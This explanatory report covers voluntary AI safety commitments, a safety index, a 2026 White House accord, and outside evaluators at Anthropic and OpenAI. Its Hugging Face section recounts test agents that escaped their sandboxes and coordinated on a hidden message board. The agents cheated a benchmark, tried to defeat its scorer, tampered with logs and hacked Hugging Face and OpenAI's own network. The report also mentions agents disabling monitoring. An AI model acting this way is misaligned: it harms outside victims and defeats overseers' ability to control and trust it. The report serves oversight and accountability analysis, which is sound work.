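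The Seoul signatories also promised to be open about how they carried out these commitments, but they may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the 2023 commitment on reports sets a deadline for reporting on an individual model. This mattered in 2025, when Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in late March but didn't publish a model card, its version of a system card, until mid-April. Google said that the March version was an experimental release and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available.

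People were already using the model, so calling it "experimental" doesn't remove the problem. Google published the report too late for outsiders to check the model before they started using it, though a delay of a few weeks matters much less if the report's purpose is to leave a record. The 2023 text requires reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope" and doesn't make the distinction between kinds of public release that Google's explanation depends on. A yes-or-no rubric would miss the delay, because a researcher who looked at the end of the year would find the model card and award the point.

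Promises of access are even harder for the public to check than promises of publication, because the testers know whether they have access but the public may have to learn it from journalists. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* repeats a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) the access they had promised.

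### Grades from a panel

An index can cover more than one set of promises and can be updated. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, graded nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) describes the method used for the previous edition, in which an independent panel of experts evaluated the companies' practices and the companies could answer a survey. The July edition has 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The grades follow the American grade-point scale, on which an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0.

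| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

The letter grades exaggerate some differences. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but it missed its old grade by only 0.02 points. The gap between Google DeepMind and Meta is much larger. None of the nine companies got above a D+ on existential safety, which concerns the risk of a catastrophe that humanity doesn't survive or recover from.

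A panel can consider things that a yes-or-no rubric misses. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. A rubric that scores only whether a company has a safety framework would give the same point before and after such a change. But another panel might grade the same evidence differently.

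The panel also relies heavily on what companies disclose about themselves, including their survey answers. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use. A customer who wants to know how easily an attacker can hijack a model will learn more from a prompt-injection benchmark.

### The Accord of September 2026

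On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names the companies as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. All except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but not in 2026.

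The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's four layers. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, have an independent outsider assess them too, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all this.

| Matter | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord |
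|---|---|---|
| When the checks apply | Major public releases within scope | Training and deployment |
| Outside check | Independent experts help with red teaming | Independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls |
| Board oversight | None | Independent committee receives reports and ensures that the company fixes problems |
| Model weights | Limited access, detection of insider threats, secure storage | Not in the four layers |
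| Publication | Reports with test results | Not in the four layers |
| Rule for withholding a model | None | None in the four layers |

The Accord covers training, so it applies to models that no customer has used yet. It also requires controls to ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, which the 2023 text barely addressed. Both are improvements, but the Accord is weaker on publication, because a company could meet all four terms without telling the public what its auditor found.

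Some terms are more precise than others. Outsiders can probably find out whether a company has a board committee and who sits on it. They would find it much harder to judge whether its internal controls are "robust", since the text sets no minimum. The promise of an outside assessment falls in between. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't establish a common or government-appointed auditor, or a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise with assessments of very different depth, and how they carry them out matters more than the wording. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which may make the terms more exact.

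No outside body enforces any of this. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements and is meant to be "morally binding". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) quotes Trump calling the approach "self-policing". If an auditor finds a serious fault, the company's board committee has to make sure that someone fixes it. That is better than leaving it to the team that wants to release the model, but the board is also responsible for the company's commercial success. The signatories acknowledge that turning the terms into law may make sense as the technology develops.

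In June 2026, Trump ordered a separate voluntary process for the government to examine frontier models before their release. In a letter of September 9, a coalition including the American advocacy group ARI (2026) asked him to publish the framework for this process, which was still confidential. While it remains confidential, outsiders can't check whether a company followed it.

Wang and colleagues had already suggested that companies making promises like these publish a report six months after signing, listing what they did to meet each commitment, including what they changed because of it. For the Accord, those reports would be due at the end of March 2027, but none of its four layers requires them.

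## A test that harmed an outsider: the Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

The Accord and the commitments before it let each company choose most of what it publishes about its safety work, but a lawsuit takes away part of that choice. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, largely because one of its security tests had harmed another company, Hugging Face, four months earlier.

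### How a test became an attack

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. Its benchmark, ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to an internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have, as is usual in capability tests. The agents ran in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

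But the sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents left notes for each other there, which grew into a message board, and they exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet. Some then looked for help with their tasks on outside sites. They found publicly exposed login credentials of Hugging Face users and combined these with previously unknown flaws to break into the company's systems. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), they ran code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

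OpenAI's two documents give the following dates.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Left a first request for help on the shared service | |
| Late May | Reached the internet | A team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator rights over the service | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
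| July 4–6 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the break-in, took the service offline and blocked the known routes |
| July 7–8 | Rebuilt the message board and found a new way out | Resumed cyber tests |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| July 13–19 | Attacked OpenAI's own research network | Investigated after an alert on July 19 |
| July 20–21 | | Connected the activity to Hugging Face, informed the company and told the public |

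Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed it on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI sent its alert three days later. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that by then the threat was contained and the FBI had been alerted.

California alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only because Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says its own monitoring started the investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the final events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, heard that they had already been revoked, and so found out that its own agents were behind the attack. OpenAI therefore seems to have discovered the agents' activity itself but learned from Hugging Face what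 they had done.

OpenAI had seen parts of the problem before the attack. A team noticed the message board in late May, about six weeks ahead. On June 27, two weeks ahead, responders understood that agents were using the shared service both as a message board and as a way into the network. But OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or grasp its importance.

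Stopping the run on June 27 might not have prevented the attack, since the agents that reached Hugging Face got out through a different flaw. Resuming testing on July 7 looks worse, because OpenAI had blocked the routes it knew about but did not yet understand that the agents were cooperating. The agents found another route the next day. The technical report concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

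### What the investigators found

OpenAI found that the agents were cheating on a test that was too hard for them. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already found the hidden answer by cheating. They had read online that the scorer also checked whether the solver had used the intended flaw, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to get round that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

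Hugging Face's technical account supports this explanation. Adrien Carreira, one of the employees who worked on it, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The explanation matters more for fixing the training than for Hugging Face, whose systems were compromised either way.

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research carried out a separate investigation of the agents' behaviour. A summary of their findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between July 7 and July 13. Within four hours, they developed a cheat that worked on the whole benchmark. They then spent days on organised attempts to make the scorer accept it, including attempts to tamper with logs.

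Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) based the full report on a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. That assurance is useful, but readers have to trust people who had agreed to let OpenAI redact the report.

The scope limits the report more than the redactions do. Fortune reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis of July 7 to 13 only, while the web version of the report gives the dates as June 26 to July 13. Both ranges leave out May, when a team noticed something, and the week in which agents attacked OpenAI's own network. The researchers also set out to understand the models rather than the staff. The public can therefore rely only on OpenAI's account and on leaks, such as the emails in which two employees had warned about poor monitoring, to learn why nobody stopped the tests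 in time.

Other companies had such incidents too. On November 12, four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), alleges that several of these developers were investigating other attacks and losses of control. Its introduction mentions Anthropic's models making a false report to the Philadelphia police and accessing paywalled vote counts in Georgia, but no specific incident at Google or Meta.

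### California's four main allegations

Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives the state's side of a dispute. No court has ruled on it, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

California alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes, under strict control and with constant oversight. According to the state, OpenAI actually removed protections for testing and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

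Removing protections is by itself a weak reason to criticise OpenAI, because AISI also removes them in its capability tests. But testers can keep monitoring on when they remove protections. OpenAI's technical report states that the guardrails in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, so OpenAI had a suitable tool and did not use it where the models were least restricted.

To win on this point, the state needs to identify specific statements and show what the facts were when OpenAI made them. It could disprove a claim that every test has human oversight more easily than a claim that the safeguards are "robust", because a company can sincerely believe its safeguards are robust until they fail.

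The state also uses OpenAI's own disclosures as evidence. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes two of them: an October report that agents inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, and later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. These disclosures may show that earlier assurances were wrong, but they also show OpenAI correcting the record. Companies may publish less in future if any admission can be cited in a complaint.

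The state alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. The introduction to the complaint doesn't identify the policies, but the decision of June 27 is an obvious candidate for a breach. If a written rule required staff to stop a test when agents got around their isolation, the advice to continue probably broke it. If there was no such rule, OpenAI may have broken no policy, but it was testing dangerous models without a clear rule for when to stop.

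This allegation relates most closely to the promise to put safety before speed, because it concerns whether the company followed a rule set in advance. Outsiders can compare OpenAI's conduct with its published framework, but only people with access to its internal policies can check whether it followed them.

According to the state, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of autonomous agents over 80 times during testing. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes a statement in which Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". That wording makes the number sound worse than the evidence supports. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

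The count of 80 incidents is hard to interpret without a definition of "loss of control", a severity ranking and the number of test runs. Eighty incidents in a thousand runs would be alarming, but 80 minor ones in ten million might reflect careful record-keeping. A company that searches its old logs thoroughly will also find more incidents than one that doesn't. Still, given the other incidents, nobody can defend the July attack as a unique accident.

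**Details allegedly withheld from investigators.** Bonta opened a formal investigation in August, and *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a subpoena at the end of September. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The state says this is why the full extent of the problem is unknown (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*).

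Companies often negotiate over how much a subpoena covers, so an incomplete answer after seven weeks doesn't prove obstruction. But it means the state sued before seeing much of the internal evidence.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He also said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that all the major AI developers had found. If other developers had similar failures, that may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. But it wouldn't refute the first allegation, because a company's description of its own safeguards can be misleading whatever its competitors do.

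### What the state would have to prove

Both of California's claims are civil, so the state has to show that its version is more likely true than not, a lower standard than in a criminal trial.

The first claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. To prove a fraudulent practice, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. Unlike in an ordinary fraud case, it doesn't have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive or that a particular customer lost money. To prove an unlawful practice, it has to show that OpenAI broke some other law. IBTimes UK reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of allowing its agents to access other organisations' systems without authorisation. Computer-crime laws usually require a person to have acted knowingly, so a court may have to decide whether a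 company acted knowingly when its agents broke in without any employee telling them to.

The second claim is public nuisance, a very old claim that governments have used against polluters. The harm must be serious and unreasonable, and it must affect a community or a considerable number of people. To decide whether the harm is unreasonable, a court weighs it against the social value of the activity. The known victims of OpenAI's agents are a limited number of organisations, so the state relies heavily on the risk to everyone who uses a computer connected to the internet.

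OpenAI can reply that dangerous-capability tests protect the public because they show a developer what safeguards a model needs. The state's answer is to compare safe testing with unsafe testing. OpenAI could presumably have learned just as much about its models in a better sandbox, so the added risk brought the public little benefit. The state's argument seems stronger, provided that a better sandbox was practical in July. OpenAI has since announced more isolated sandboxes.

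The dispute about early warnings matters to both claims. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. The agents escaped in July through a new flaw, which helps OpenAI. But OpenAI had known since May that agents were getting around their isolation, which made a further escape easier to foresee.

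California is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC are the two named defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. If the court instead counted every Californian who saw a misleading statement, a million violations would cost each defendant $2.5 billion. The way the court counts could therefore matter more than the amount per violation.

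The other remedies may have a greater effect on testing. In *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, Bonk (2026) reports that the lawsuit would compel OpenAI to use monitoring systems and secure test environments. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Those profits would be hard to calculate because the model that did most of the damage was never on sale.

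The nonprofits are suing under the same competition law, but unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties and have to show that they lost money or property themselves.

In a November 22 newsletter, Bonta wrote that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The state could win both claims without proving this. A misleading statement is unlawful whether a company made it to save time or through carelessness, and an unsafe test can be a nuisance even if it delayed a release. A verdict against OpenAI would therefore not settle whether the company put speed ahead of safety, though the evidence at trial might.

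### What subpoenas and discovery can reach

That evidence may be more valuable to outsiders than the penalties. A state attorney general can use an investigative subpoena to demand documents before filing a lawsuit. Once the case is under way, each side can use discovery to demand documents from the other, send it written questions and question witnesses under oath. If OpenAI refuses, the state can ask a judge to order it to comply.

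Investigators first have to make sure the records survive. On August 3, a coalition of 15 states led by Iowa wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that the states told the company to keep everything "relating in any way" to the intrusion. In practice, the letter makes it much harder for OpenAI to excuse a missing message later, although the Iowa Attorney General's Office presents it as a demand for accountability in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama, a member of the coalition, issued its own subpoena on August 24 (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

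In California's case, the useful records would include the messages around the June 27 alert, the policy in force that day, and whatever OpenAI's leaders were told before testing resumed on July 7. The state could ask who made the decision and whether anyone mentioned a deadline. It could also ask for the planned release dates of the models under test and the reasons for every change to those dates. This information would make it easier to estimate how long safety work had delayed a release.

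METR and Redwood could see material that no system card contains, but OpenAI set the period and agreed to the access. In discovery, OpenAI can object to a request, but it can't decide the scope alone. Its lawyers may still withhold legal advice and ask the court to keep trade secrets sealed. A settlement could end the case before the public sees anything. Even complete records contain only what people wrote down or are willing to swear to.

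The lawsuit is also slow, and it began only after an outsider had been harmed. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own network, no victim would have published anything on July 16, and the state might never have started asking questions.

### Duties that apply without a lawsuit

California already had a law on frontier developers when the attack happened. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anyone can check a developer's website to see whether it has published a framework, but outsiders still lack the records to check whether the developer follows it. SB 53 also prohibits materially false statements about whether a developer is following its framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, 400 times the amount in California's complaint. The attorney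 general has to go to court to collect them.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls counts only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face attack didn't meet the definition because it injured nobody. The reports are confidential, so the public can't easily tell whether a developer has filed one.

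SB 53's protection for staff who report dangers may reveal more about companies' conduct than any other part of the law. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents may report serious dangers to the authorities, and the company may not punish them for it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A person who read the June 27 alert could tell investigators which documents to request. Bonta's office is asking people with relevant information to come forward, the Los Angeles Times reports. But someone has to notice a problem and be willing to take the risk of reporting it, and the protection doesn't cover everyone who works at a developer.

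Illinois will require audits from 2028. An audit could check conduct routinely, before anyone is hurt, if the auditor can choose records at random and interview the staff who created them. An auditor who only confirms that a framework exists and managers have signed it would have found nothing wrong at OpenAI in June.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories write a safety framework, give regulators a report on each of their most advanced models and report serious incidents. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report is due within five days. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover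 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Duty | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework (SB 53) | Paperwork |
| Follow the framework (SB 53) | Conduct, if the state can obtain the records |
| Report incidents (SB 53 and the EU Code) | Conduct, but only incidents that the company detects and that fit the definition |
| Protect staff who report problems (SB 53) | Conduct, if someone comes forward |
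| Undergo audits (Illinois, from 2028) | Either, depending on what the auditor may examine |
| Send model reports to regulators (EU Code) | Mostly paperwork |
| Submit to evaluation by the Commission (AI Act) | The model's behaviour, rather than the company's past decisions |

The EU's powers would have been of limited use against the July attack. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, and the model behind most of the attack was never meant to be released. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, was already on sale, so the Commission would have had a better basis for asking about it.

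## Evaluators inside the company: METR at Anthropic and four assessors at OpenAI

A company can also let outsiders see its records before anyone is harmed. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in autumn 2026, on very different terms. METR, which had complained in 2025 about how little time it had to test o3, took part at both companies.

### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, estimates how much AI speeds up the company's development of new AI. If the effect is large, dangerous abilities may arrive faster than Anthropic can test for them or build safeguards. The assessment draws on far more internal data than outsiders usually get, although readers can see only part of that data.

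METR's researchers worked on the assessment for about 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. The list of data that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, headcount, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. The researchers also interviewed about 15 key employees on topics agreed in advance, which excluded the most sensitive ones. Anthropic refused a small number of requests for data. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores for them.

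Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that is easy to grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
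|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |
| Benchmark scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark scores, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark scores, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The benchmark figures come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests into one number. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa adds that most of the other assumptions about task difficulty fit the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the lower figure of 1.4. At 1.1, Anthropic would hardly have sped up. The published scores therefore support some acceleration, but METR's confidence in a figure near two rests partly on evidence the public can't see.

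Employees estimated a much larger effect in informal Slack polls in October, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and even an accurate estimate wouldn't mean that the company was moving 12 times faster. If AI makes half of a project 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 ≈ 0.54 of the original time, which makes it only about 1.8 times as fast.

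METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the current acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it considered that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report. If the pace had doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without that extra help would be 1.2. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more of them, but another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

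METR's access mattered most for assessing recent months. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR reached 1.9 by including newer unreleased models. The internal models make a lasting change look more likely. Public launches alone could reasonably be read as a single jump in the spring with no faster progress after it.

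### The public risk report and the private one

On the same day, METR published a review of the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. Anthropic had written public and private versions, and METR read both. The public version gave the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true factor above two plausible.

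According to Brinsa, METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" was more informative than "less than two". The American news site KSL quoted METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The public sentence was literally true, since the private figure of 1.97 is less than two. Readers could still conclude that Anthropic was well short of two, and nobody outside could have corrected them without seeing both versions. In Anthropic's favour, the public report did admit to growing doubt. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that the company had lowered its confidence because its most concrete tests no longer registered further improvement.

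The difference matters because Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July 15 models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that thezvi quotes. She wrote that, on her reading of the November report, Anthropic seemed to have crossed it.

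A company can cross a threshold without breaching its policy, but if it decides for itself when it has crossed one, it can delay the consequences by interpreting an ambiguous result in its own favour. METR's review provided a second assessment of such a result, based on the company's own data.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version. METR could disclose that there were redactions, say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material, and publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR concedes that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

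Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for carrying out the scaling policy, explained the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had made the right trade-off. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would analyze where it stood against its policy.

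The roadmap argument is convincing for methods. If one change in training explained much of the progress, rivals would copy it within weeks. The argument is less convincing for numbers, because a rival that learned Anthropic's rate of progress would know that Anthropic is fast but not how to catch up. KSL reports that the redactions also limited how detailed METR's estimates of the acceleration could be. Commercial and safety motives would often lead Anthropic to delete the same paragraph, so a reader can't tell which motive decided it. Anthropic was also preparing that month to sell shares to the public, which gave it more reason than usual to care what became known.

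METR saw no significant bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its understanding had changed several times as it received more information. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge whether METR's final conclusion was right.

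Anthropic could have someone check the hidden evidence without publishing it. A second group of evaluators could read all 100 pages and say whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Thezvi wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

### Six METR staff with access like employees

McCandlish wrote that the work behind the acceleration report is separate from Anthropic's programme of embedded evaluators and began well before it. Under that programme, outside assessors work inside the company with access to its systems and staff. The two arrangements also have different terms.

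Anthropic announced the programme on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a month after its chief executive promised stronger outside assessment. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

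METR may publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without prior approval. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly dispute them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

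METR has the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's permission to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio started at that level by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and may publish without approval, subject to redactions they can contest. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has had early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

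If these terms had applied to the acceleration report, Anthropic would have had to justify each redaction under a narrow category instead of removing whatever was not yet public. Readers might then have seen much more of the evidence. But METR's most useful data on acceleration concerned how Anthropic trains its models, and in its October post Anthropic names computing power and training among the matters it can't share publicly. It will become clear how narrow the categories are when there is a first dispute over whether they cover such data.

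According to a Reuters article published by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI both initially sought a large say in what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published its own proposal, under which developers would allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and would be open about redactions and limits on access.

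### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its programme on November 16, the day California sued the company. It signed separate agreements with four organisations, each for a particular task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", which may include model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord.

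**Apollo Research** has the most detailed terms. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. Apollo divides this into four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
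4. Their reasoning would give it away if they did.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on incentives in training and one on the other matters. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

**METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can examine checkpoints and monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on agreement about its scope.

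**Transluce**, a research lab that studies how AI systems behave, will examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after a model's main training. The first engagement lasts six weeks. According to thezvi, Transluce can't publicly share results about internal-only models. A follow-up assessment of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, would include information on how test results influence release decisions.

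**Goodfire** specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and will publish some of what they learn. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own staff, so thezvi compares it to contract work. It may be very useful for safety, but the public won't learn much from it about OpenAI's conduct.

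The table compares the terms at the two companies. For Anthropic it covers only METR, the one evaluator at the highest level.

| Matter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | A separate agreed task for each assessor |
| Size and length | Six METR employees | Apollo: six people for four months; Transluce: six weeks at first |
| Systems | Roughly those of the risk-assessment teams | Those agreed for each task; no internal Slack |
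| Staff | Encouraged to share information as with colleagues | Apollo and Transluce: pre-approved staff, with a process for asking to speak to others |
| Withheld material | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture | Apollo: whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Publication | No prior approval | Apollo: two reports; Transluce: nothing on internal-only models |
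| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR may dispute in public | Apollo: confidential information, including evidence; it may explain the effect |

### The dispute over Altman's pledge

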